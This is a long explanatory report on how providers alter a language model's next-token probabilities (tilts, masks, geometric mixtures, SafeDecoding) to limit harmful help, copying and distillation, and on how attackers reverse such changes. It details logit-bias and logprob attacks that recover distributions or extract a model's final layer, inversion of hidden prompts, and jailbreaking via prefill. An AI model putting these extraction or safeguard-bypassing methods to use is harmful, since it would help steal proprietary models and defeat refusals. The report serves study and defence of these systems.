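# Changing a language model's output probabilities to limit misuse, and attempts to undo the change

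## What are output probabilities, and which misuses can changing them limit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software generates a chatbot's reply by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again, over and over. The provider, meaning whoever runs the model and decides what users receive, can change these probabilities before the software picks a token, making some tokens less likely and ruling others out. Providers and researchers have proposed such changes to keep a model from helping with crimes, reciting copyrighted text, or supplying a competitor with training material. In this report, an attacker is anyone who tries to undo the change or regain what it denies.

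### From scores to words

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, follow the phrase "So long and thanks for" through one step, with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

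p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(w) is the logit of the word w, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. For "all", e to the power 1.2 is about 3.32, the four exponentials add up to 7.49, and the probability is 0.44. The four probabilities form the next-token distribution. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this distribution, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against each of the others by e, or about 2.7.

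Decoding turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which here is "all". The same prompt therefore always gives the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities gives more variety, but it can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary has so many odd tokens that one sometimes gets chosen, even though each is very unlikely.

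Providers usually choose something in between. Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before softmax. A value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities so they add up to one. The table applies these settings to the textbook's logits. Its last column shows a mask, which sets a chosen token's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

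| Token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 10 | Top-k, k = 2 | "all" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.26 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.15 |

A tilt changes probabilities less drastically than a mask. It multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor that rewards or penalises the token, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Both methods also affect later tokens. After the software picks "all", the model runs on the longer phrase and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If a mask had forced a different word, the model would have computed every later distribution from a different text.

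### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A provider that alters probabilities wants to know how much it has altered them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With P for the original distribution and Q for the released one, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) ln(Q(w) / P(w))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the released distribution from the original is the average, over tokens drawn from the released distribution, of the logarithm of each token's released probability divided by its original probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

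In the example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the distribution by about 0.08 nats, and masking "all" moves it by about 0.59. If the divergence is instead measured from the original distribution P to the released distribution Q, the mask's divergence is infinite, because P gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and Q never produces it. A provider that limits the change to some number of nats therefore also has to state the direction. The control strength is the setting that fixes how far the released distribution may move.

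### Training, reasoning and ways in

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine its logits. Fine-tuning is further training on new data after the long initial phase, to suit the model to a task or make it more useful generally. At this later stage, developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward comes from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

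Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that have recently made fine-tuning much cheaper. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but it learns more from each token if the service also reveals the teacher's probabilities, because they show how likely the alternatives were.

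Many current models write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. The trace helps the model with hard problems. It is also especially good training data for a student model because it shows how to break a problem down as well as the answer.

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards to produce harmful content. Prefill is an interface option that lets the user write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. It has legitimate uses, such as keeping answers in a fixed format, but it also lets the user control the opening words, where a refusal would normally begin. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers prefill, while the American developer Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with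 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Who the attackers are and what they want

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They wanted help with hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, and biological and conventional weapons. Such attackers need the content of an answer, and its wording hardly matters. If a provider makes one phrasing unlikely, its probability passes to other phrasings, some of which may be just as useful. An effective change therefore has to follow the meaning of an answer as the model generates it.

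Changing output probabilities cannot limit some kinds of misuse. In one of Anthropic's cases, a China-based studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, and these personas talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange, so no rule about the next token could distinguish these messages from innocent ones.

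Reproducing protected text is a different problem because the exact wording matters. Copyright gives an owner exclusive rights to reproduce and distribute a work, and models learn from enormous collections of text that include such works. Jurafsky and Martin explain that training penalises a model at each position by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Training therefore raises those probabilities towards one, and when a passage recurs often in the data, the repeated increases can lead the model to continue it word for word. The attacker may be a reader who wants a book without paying, or someone who wants to extract training data for other reasons. A user with no bad intent can also ask an ordinary question and receive a copied paragraph.

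Small changes to token probabilities can greatly change how often a model reproduces a long passage. If the model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99, it produces the entire passage in about 37% of attempts. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about one of every 38,000 attempts.

Distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil their models without permission to train rival ones, against the terms of use. This takes organisation and a large number of exchanges with the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million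 exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The same month, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies.

These attackers want capability, above all in coding, tool use and reasoning, for a fraction of the time and money it would take to develop it themselves. They benefit from what a student model learns from a large collection of answers, and no single answer matters much to them. A provider can therefore, in principle, keep each answer useful to its reader while making the collection less useful for training. Antidistillation aims to do this by altering the teacher model's outputs so that a student learns less from them. Distillation is also a safety concern because, as Anthropic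 points out, the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

Rivals can use outputs for more than imitation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. A grade is only a few tokens long, so a provider can't change it much without making it plainly wrong.

### Other places to intervene

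Changing the distribution at decoding is one of several ways a provider can limit misuse, and it is easily confused with the others. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the method lowers the probability of tokens likely to lead to harmful text at each step while trying to keep the prose fluent. Some methods identify these tokens with an additional classifier, and others use a reward model that scores the partial text. The main model's weights do not change.

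Retraining changes a model's weights, and through them its output probabilities. If a developer publishes the weights for download, they include any changes made by fine-tuning, though whoever downloads the model can fine-tune it again. Changes made at the decoding stage are lost, because whoever runs the downloaded model also chooses how to decode its output. However, a provider that runs the model itself can adjust a decoding rule in an afternoon, or apply it only to some users.

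A filter checks a complete answer and then blocks it, or cuts or replaces parts of it. A decoding rule has to work with unfinished sentences, but it can steer the model towards a harmless continuation and spare the user a blank refusal. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) puts both decoding methods and after-the-fact rewriting in a broad class of output-level methods.

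Identity checks, request caps, regional restrictions and bans limit access to the service without changing the text. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the laboratories it accuses got in through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic reports that laboratories also buy saved conversations from third parties, which they can do without an account. Changes to the text remain in those conversations when they are resold.

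Providers can combine these measures. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Detection then triggers the change, and other users get unaltered answers unless they are wrongly suspected.

### Two meanings of undoing a change

Whether an attacker has "undone" a change depends on what the word means, and researchers have used it in two senses.

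An attacker may try to recover, exactly or approximately, the probabilities the model gave before the provider altered them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, describe how this can happen when the alteration is fixed, so that the same input always yields the same altered logits. The attacker collects many pairs of inputs and outputs and uses them to learn a function that reverses the alteration, which recovers the original logits. The difficulty depends heavily on what the interface returns. Early services often returned the logarithms of token probabilities along with the text, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. An attacker who sees only text has to estimate each probability from repeated answers for every new context.

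In the other sense, undoing the change means recovering the benefit it denied, by any method. Someone seeking harmful help succeeds by getting usable instructions in any wording, and the reader who wants the book succeeds by getting the passage. A distiller succeeds by training a student about as good as one trained on unaltered answers, so Libon and colleagues judge attacks by the student's accuracy on test questions. Their attacker can delete bad passages or ask a question again without learning any of the original probabilities.

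Recovering a model's original output probabilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for misusing it. If training has already taught the model to refuse a request, an attacker who perfectly recovers its original distribution will mostly get a refusal. A distiller, who trains a student model on another model's outputs, can fail to recover any of the original probabilities and still produce a good student, because imperfect answers are often good enough to train on once the worst are removed. Recovery and successful misuse coincide most closely when a distiller wants to train on the probabilities themselves, because the original distribution is then what the provider was trying to withhold.

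## How are the probabilities changed, and when can the change be reversed?

A provider that makes some tokens less likely must make others more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Many new distributions achieve a given amount of suppression, and the tilt is the one closest to the original. A mask is the extreme case of a tilt, and blending the model with another model is a special case.

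### The tilt as the smallest sufficient change

Suppose the provider gives every token w a score v(w), which is high when the token is unwelcome. The score might come from a classifier that detects harmful text, from a list of protected passages, or from an estimate of how much a student would learn. With P for the original distribution, the tilt releases

Q(w) = P(w) exp(−λ v(w)) / Z

Here λ is the control strength, and Z is the sum of P(w) exp(−λ v(w)) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. Equivalently, the provider subtracts λ v(w) from the logit of w before softmax. When λ = 0, the probabilities don't change.

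Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, derive this rule as the answer to an optimisation problem. Their provider is a teacher trying to keep a student from learning, but the argument works for any score. Among all distributions whose KL divergence from the original stays within a budget, the provider wants the one with the lowest average score. Take any rival distribution R. Putting the formula for Q into the definition of KL divergence gives

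KL(R‖Q) = KL(R‖P) + λ E_R[v] + ln Z

where E_R[v] is the average score under R. The left side is zero when R is Q and positive otherwise, so the sum KL(R‖P) + λ E_R[v] is smallest when R is Q itself. If R stays at least as close to P as Q does, its average score can't be lower than Q's, because then its sum would be lower too. So for any amount of movement that a tilt uses up, no other distribution suppresses the score further.

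Allouah and colleagues average their budget over all prompts and use a single λ for all of them. Prompts with nothing to suppress use none of the budget, which leaves more for the others, so the change can be large on a few prompts even when the average is small. The theorem also applies to whole answers. Providers can't score every possible answer, so they apply the tilt one token at a time, an approximation that introduces errors.

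### A worked example

Suppose a model has memorised the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and after "It was the best of" it gives "times" a probability of 0.6, "friends" 0.3 and "days" 0.1. The provider puts a penalty of 2 on "times" (λv = 2) and none on the other two words. This multiplies the probability of "times" by e⁻², or about 0.135, which reduces it from 0.6 to 0.081. The three numbers now add up to 0.481, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.17 for "times", 0.62 for "friends" and 0.21 for "days".

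"Friends" is still three times as likely as "days", because a tilt doesn't change the odds between equally penalised tokens. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is 0.39 nats. If the provider had instead cut "times" to the same 0.17 and given all the freed probability to "friends", the divergence would have been 0.44 nats.

As the penalty grows, the factor for "times" approaches zero and the tilt approaches a mask, which leaves 0.75 for "friends" and 0.25 for "days". The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original is 0.92 nats. Masking tokens whose original probabilities add up to m gives a divergence of −ln(1 − m) nats, which is close to zero for tokens the model would rarely have chosen and rises steeply as m approaches 1. If "times" had started at 0.99, as a word in a well-memorised sentence might, masking it would have given a divergence of 4.6 nats. A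 provider that sets a limit below the mask's divergence can use only a tilt.

When the score is graded, with a slightly different value for every token, increasing λ pushes the probability of every token except the lowest-scoring one toward zero, however poorly that remaining token fits the context. A provider that wants to mask only a chosen set of tokens needs a score that is equal for all the others.

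A geometric mixture multiplies the probabilities of two models, each raised to a power, and rescales. It is the tilt that results when v(w) is the logarithm of P(w) divided by S(w), where S is the other model's distribution. Substituting this score into the formula gives

Q(w) ∝ P(w)^(1−λ) S(w)^λ

with λ between 0 and 1, and the sign ∝ meaning "equal after rescaling". The penalty falls on tokens that the main model favours more than the other model does. Allouah and colleagues use a small proxy student as the other model, on the reasoning that a large gap marks something the student has yet to learn. In the settings they report as representative, the proxy's weight λ is 0.65 for one set of mathematics problems and 0.75 for a harder set. DExperts, a decoding method from 2021, also combines models in this way to steer text towards or away from an attribute.

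The table continues the example with a second model, which gives the three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The two models have equal weight.

| Token | Original | Tilt, penalty 2 | Mask | Second model | Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| times | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| friends | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| days | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
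| KL divergence from original, nats | 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 | | 0.10 |

### Working backwards

An attacker who sees the tilted distribution and knows the penalty can undo the tilt by multiplying the released probability of "times" by e squared, about 7.39, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Even with the rounded figures, 0.17 becomes 1.26, the total becomes 2.09, and dividing each value by that total recovers the original 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

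An attacker who does not know the penalty can't undo the change from the released probabilities alone, because 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21 could also be an unaltered distribution. But the attacker can calculate the penalty after seeing the original probabilities once in the same context. The original odds of "times" against "friends" were 2 to 1, and the released odds are 0.27 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.27 is 2, which is the penalty.

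A mask destroys the information that this calculation needs. It sets a word's probability to zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. It preserves only the odds between the remaining words, so many different original distributions lead to the same result. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) all become (0, 0.75, 0.25) when the provider masks "times".

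A strong tilt comes close to this in practice. With a penalty of 10, the released probability of "times" is about 0.00007. A factor that would reverse the tilt still exists, but a service that rounds to three decimals would show the probability as 0.000.

To reverse a geometric mixture, the attacker divides each released probability by S(w)^λ, raises the result to the power 1/(1−λ) and rescales. The attacker needs to know the weight λ and the second model's probabilities S(w), and the calculation magnifies errors. At a weight of 0.75 the power is 4, so a 1% error in a released probability grows to about 4%. At a weight of 1 the released probabilities depend only on the second model, so the original model's probabilities can't be recovered from them.

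An attacker who knows the penalty can reverse it using samples of text instead of probabilities. Out of 1,000 continuations drawn from the tilted distribution, about 169 will begin with "times". If the attacker gives each of these a weight of 7.39 and every other continuation a weight of 1, the weighted proportions are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. No such weighting can reverse a mask on "times", because none of the samples will begin with that word.

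### What an outsider can see

How fully an attacker can reverse the change depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can bypass the decoding rule and compute the original distribution directly, though any refusals trained into the weights remain. Other attackers must use an API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a hosted model, and see only what the provider returns, which is at most the full distribution after the change. If the provider used a penalty to reweight the probabilities, an attacker who sees that full distribution must still work out the penalty to recover the original.

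Many APIs have returned only text, or text with the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the few most likely tokens. Some also let users adjust the logits. OpenAI documents a logit_bias parameter, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user names, before sampling. Developers use it to ban words or to keep output in a fixed format. If a provider banned a token by subtracting 100 from its logit, an attacker could cancel the ban by adding 100, so an effective mask has to be applied after the user's bias.

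An attacker who sees only the generated text has to estimate a token's probability by sampling repeatedly and counting how often the token appears. A token with a probability of 0.001 has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and it takes about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. Estimating this one token's probability in one context to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 samples, because the attacker needs to see the token around 100 times.

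An attacker also can't distinguish a masked token from one with a small probability by counting samples. If a token doesn't appear in 3,000 samples, the attacker can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.001. Top-k sampling makes the distinction harder because it removes rare tokens, and greedy decoding reveals only the most probable token.

If users can adjust a token's logit bias, they can estimate its original odds with far fewer samples, even if the service returns no probabilities. Adding about 6.9 to the logit of a token with probability 0.001 raises its probability to about 0.5. A hundred samples are then enough to estimate its new odds to within about 20%, and subtracting the known bias from the log-odds gives the original log-odds. Without the bias, the same accuracy takes about 25,000 samples.

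### Recovering distributions through an API

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a systematic procedure for recovering the probabilities using logit biases. The procedure sets the temperature to zero so that the service always returns the top token. For each token in the vocabulary, it then uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes that token the top one. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit, and all the gaps together determine the distribution. The number of queries is the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision wanted.

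An attacker can do this with fewer calls if the service reports logprobs. For example, a service might report them for only the five most likely tokens, and the attacker wants the probability of a token outside the top five. The most likely token, which serves as the reference, has a probability of 0.6. When the attacker adds 10 to the hidden token's logit, the reported probabilities become 0.957 for the hidden token and 0.026 for the reference token, a ratio of 36.7. Dividing this ratio by e to the power 10, about 22,026, removes the effect of the bias and gives 0.00167. Multiplying by 0.6 gives the hidden token's original probability, 0.001. One call can recover the probabilities of four hidden tokens this way, since the reference token takes one of the five places.

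Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, calculated that recovering a full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, takes 25,000 calls. They also found that OpenAI's service gave slightly different answers to identical queries, as if it chose at random among several copies of the model. They could sort the results by copy using the gap between the two top unbiased tokens. With four copies, this limited randomness raises the number of calls to 133,000, which slows an attacker but doesn't stop one.

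Attackers can greatly reduce the number of calls they need by using the structure of the model itself. Just before computing the logits, a language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state, perhaps 4,096 of them. A final matrix of weights turns the hidden state into 100,000 logits. Those logits can't vary freely, since 4,096 numbers determine them all. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of the collected ones. The attacker then needs only about 4,096 logits of a new distribution to compute the rest, and Finlayson and colleagues estimate that getting them takes 800 calls. Collecting the original lists is expensive, but attackers need to do it only once and can share the results.

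| Access | What the attacker obtains | Cost of one full distribution, 100,000-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Original distribution | One run of the model |
| All probabilities | Released distribution | One call |
| Top five logprobs and adjustable bias | Released distribution | About 25,000 calls, or 800 after the initial collection |
| Top token and adjustable bias, no logprobs | Released distribution, to a chosen precision | About 800,000 calls by binary search |
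| Text alone | Frequencies of the commoner tokens | About 1,000 samples per sighting of a token at 0.001 |

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the same structure to extract the final matrix. They sent random prompts and counted how many independent directions the resulting logits spanned. When they checked the method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the true size of the hidden state. The collected logits also reveal the final matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted this matrix from two production models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that size at about 4,096.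 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did not extract GPT-3.5 Turbo's full matrix, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version.

Carlini and colleagues then asked how far a provider could restrict the interface before the attack failed. They considered an API that returns only the top token's logprob and lets the user lower a logit by exactly 1. Lowering the logit of a token with probability 0.001 frees about 0.0006 of probability, which raises a top token's probability from 0.6 to 0.6004. An attacker can calculate the hidden token's probability from that rise, but only to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for the best method with five logprobs. When the API returned no logprobs, their best method still reached 18 bits with 3.7 queries per logit. A plain binary search needs far more queries, so this result weakens the case for relying on the cost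 of queries alone as a defense.

These experiments recovered whatever distribution the service sampled from. None of the targets had a known tilt, and if one had, the attackers would have recovered the tilted version. However, attackers could use the hidden-state structure to reverse some changes. A penalty on a few tokens pushes the logits out of the pattern that the final matrix allows. An attacker who has learned the pattern from unaltered contexts could notice the mismatch and compute the original logits of the penalised tokens from the tens of thousands that the provider didn't change. The same calculation would recover a masked token's logit. A mask destroys the information in the three-word example, but a real vocabulary is so redundant that the other tokens may still contain it. This method needs thousands of precise logits per context, and it fails if the provider changes the logits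 of most tokens.

### Why providers withdrew probabilities

A next-token distribution also contains information about the text that led to it. Companies often put hidden instructions ahead of a user's message, and Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts from a single distribution. Their model recovered 27% of the test prompts for Llama 2 7B word for word. A comparable model for the chat version, which used samples of text instead of probabilities, recovered none exactly.

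They also replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and measured how the next-token distribution changed. When the replaced word was far before the predicted token, the KL divergence was close to zero, but many digits of the small probabilities still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, so a provider can keep it small and still reveal a lot of information through the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

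*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) exploits the size of the hidden state to recover hidden prompts more accurately and from fewer logprobs. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method needs only about 4,600 logprobs per step, where the earlier method needed 100,277. This makes it practical to use logprobs from many steps, which helps because some parts of a hidden prompt influence the answer only later on. The method recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, against 23% for the best earlier method based on logprobs. It recovered 33% for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, and Nazir and colleagues attribute the lower rate to more thorough training after pretraining.

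OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. All the available defences have some drawback for legitimate users. Removing the bias parameter stops every attack in that study, but developers use the parameter to control output. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve part of that use. Forbidding bias and logprobs in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. Carlini and colleagues also made the small model GPT-2 look wider than it was by adding random dimensions to its final layer, with weights too small to affect its predictions much. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits so that an attacker miscounts the dimensions, an approach adapted from methods that hide a statistical mark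 in text.

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers should consider leaving the access in place. Customers can use the pattern in a model's logits as a fingerprint to check which model they are getting. If the logits change while the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could detect some tilts the same way. Finlayson and colleagues also thought the access did providers little harm, since knowing the size of the hidden state does not help a rival build a better model. That argument is fair for the architecture but weaker for full distributions, which are valuable for training a student model.

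An API could instead return the order of the tokens without their probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that an attacker can still approximately reconstruct the model's final layer from a complete ranking. Returning only a short list of top tokens prevents this, and a list of the right length can still identify the model. They write that access to probabilities has become "increasingly rare".

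In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove logprob requests when migrating unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The migration instructions also rule out the temperature parameter when reasoning is on, which removes the standard way to force the top token in a binary search. Access can be unreliable even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users testing GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in that mode could get the chosen token's logprob but often received server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives.

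Google added logprobs to the Gemini API and then removed them for newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced their availability on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro now failed. On Google's developer forum, a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* describes the behaviour as intended and says logprobs are "no longer returned for 3.X models". An attacker must therefore once again estimate these models' probabilities by sampling repeatedly and counting how often each output appears.

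### Learning to invert a fixed change

Temperature is the simplest of the fixed changes that an attacker can learn to reverse from examples. If a provider always samples at temperature τ = 0.5, each released probability is the square of the original, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An attacker can find τ from one original distribution and its released counterpart, then undo the change in every context by taking square roots and rescaling. The attacker can reverse a constant penalty on a particular token just as easily. If the penalty varies with the text, the attacker needs more pairs to train a model that predicts the original distribution from the released one. This works only if different original distributions produce different released ones.

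An attacker who saved outputs from before the provider introduced the change can pair them with altered outputs for the same prompts. If the provider alters answers only for suspected distillers, as the American agencies recommend, an attacker who controls both a suspected account and an unsuspected one can also collect pairs. Otherwise, the attacker can produce pairs by applying the defence they think the provider uses to a model of their own, but what the inverting model learns from those pairs may not carry over to the provider's model.

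Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before language models became the main concern. In 2021, Ma, Chen and colleagues introduced the "nasty teacher", a classifier trained to keep its top answer correct while moving its other probabilities far from those of a normal classifier. A normal classifier's smaller probabilities reflect resemblances, such as a cat looking more like a dog than a lorry. A nasty teacher's are misleading about these resemblances, and "student" models trained on its outputs did markedly worse. The change was built into the weights, so the same picture always produced the same distorted probabilities.

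D-DAE, which Chen, Guan and colleagues published in 2023, attacks defences that disturb a classifier's outputs. One component detects the kind of disturbance, and another, a generative model, restores an approximation of the original probabilities. The attacker then trains a substitute classifier on the restored outputs. Restoring the outputs made the substitutes substantially more accurate on several standard image datasets.

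Randomness helps the provider only if the attacker can't average it away. If the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit it reports, an attacker can reduce the error to about 0.1 by repeating a query 100 times and averaging the results. Noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key stays the same when the query is repeated, so averaging doesn't remove it, and without the key the attacker has no simple rule to learn. The attacker may still be able to get fresh noise to average over by making small changes to the prompt that keep its meaning.

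The classifier results apply only partly to language models. The classifiers chose among a small set of categories, often ten, and returned a probability for each. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step, and a service that returns only text reveals just one token sampled from each distribution. An attacker using such a service has to estimate the distorted distributions by sampling before learning to invert them, which takes thousands of queries per context.

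## Can changed probabilities stop a model from giving harmful answers?

Changing a model's output probabilities can make it refuse most of the jailbreak prompts that researchers have tried on it, with little damage to its ordinary answers. The protection is much weaker against attackers who can write the start of the model's answer or ask the same question hundreds of times.

### Steering away from toxic text

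Early decoding methods tried to keep models from writing insults. *GeDi* (2020) trains a guiding model that predicts the next token under a label such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". If the guide gives an insult a probability of 0.02 under the toxic label and 0.001 under the non-toxic one, the insult is 20 times as likely in toxic text, so decoding lowers its probability in the main model's output. *GeDi* trains the guide both to predict text and to tell the labels apart, because models trained only to predict text tend to be poorer classifiers.

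*DExperts* (2021) steers a main model with two other models, an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. At each step it adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the main model's logits, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. This tilts the main model's probabilities toward tokens to which the expert gives a higher probability than the anti-expert does. With α = 1, a token to which the anti-expert gives 20 times the expert's probability becomes 20 times less likely relative to a token to which both give the same probability.

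*Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared GeDi and DExperts on 10,000 harmless openings, each of which GPT-2 Large continued 25 times. Without either method, an opening had a 52% chance of getting at least one toxic continuation. GeDi reduced this to 22% and DExperts to 13%. GeDi's text was also much less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts a text, was 60, compared with 32 for DExperts and 25 for the unaltered model.

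### Subtracting a model that has the unwanted knowledge

Unlearning usually means retraining a model until it loses some knowledge. A decoding-time version leaves the weights unchanged and subtracts the scores of a second model, which has the unwanted knowledge, from the original model's scores. Niu and colleagues' method, DetoxiGen, does this for toxic language. Its second model is the same GPT-2 with 100 artificial tokens placed before the prompt. They trained only those tokens, on about 160,000 toxic comments, so the second model takes very little extra memory.

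DetoxiGen gives each token a score of p + α(p − d), where p is the main model's probability for the token and d is the toxic model's. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest. At α = 5, the strength Niu and colleagues chose, DetoxiGen masks every token for which d is more than 1.2 times p. The chance of a toxic continuation fell to 11.5%, with a perplexity of 27.5.

This method removes dangerous knowledge less easily than a toxic tone. The subtraction works only where the two models' predictions differ, and a model that already knows a dangerous fact will make largely the same predictions as one trained on it. Suppose the main model gives the next word of a dangerous recipe a probability of 0.95 and the second model gives it 0.97. At α = 5, the formula lowers the probability only to 0.85. The provider also has to build and protect a model that specialises in dangerous material,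 and the original weights still contain all of that knowledge.

Using a small second model to save compute doesn't work well either. Niu and colleagues got the best results when both models were the same size and shared weights. Among the GPT-2 pairs, the largest model with the smallest second model produced the most toxic output.

### How SafeDecoding changes the first words

Toxic answers usually contain toxic words, but instructions for a crime can consist almost entirely of ordinary ones. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore focused on the start of the answer, where a model usually either agrees to help or refuses. In the next-token distributions from successful jailbreaks, words that begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", were still among the top tokens even when "Sure" was by far the most likely first word. Refusal had become unlikely but was still possible,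 so a decoding rule could amplify the probability of those words.

The method first needs an expert, a copy of the model that refuses more readily. Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests covering 18 categories and had the model answer each one twice. GPT-4 checked the answers, and the researchers kept only clear refusals, at most 72 training examples. Fine-tuning the copy on these took less than a minute. They used the model's own refusals because training on public datasets would have changed the expert's first words too much, leaving it few likely tokens in common with the original. Decoding could then have produced ungrammatical text.

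When a user sends a prompt, both models compute a next-token distribution. SafeDecoding takes the k most likely tokens from each, using the smallest k for which the two lists share at least five tokens. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates. Each one gets the score

p + α(p′ − p)

where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which magnifies the expert's disagreement with the original. They applied the rule to the first two tokens only and let the original model write the rest.

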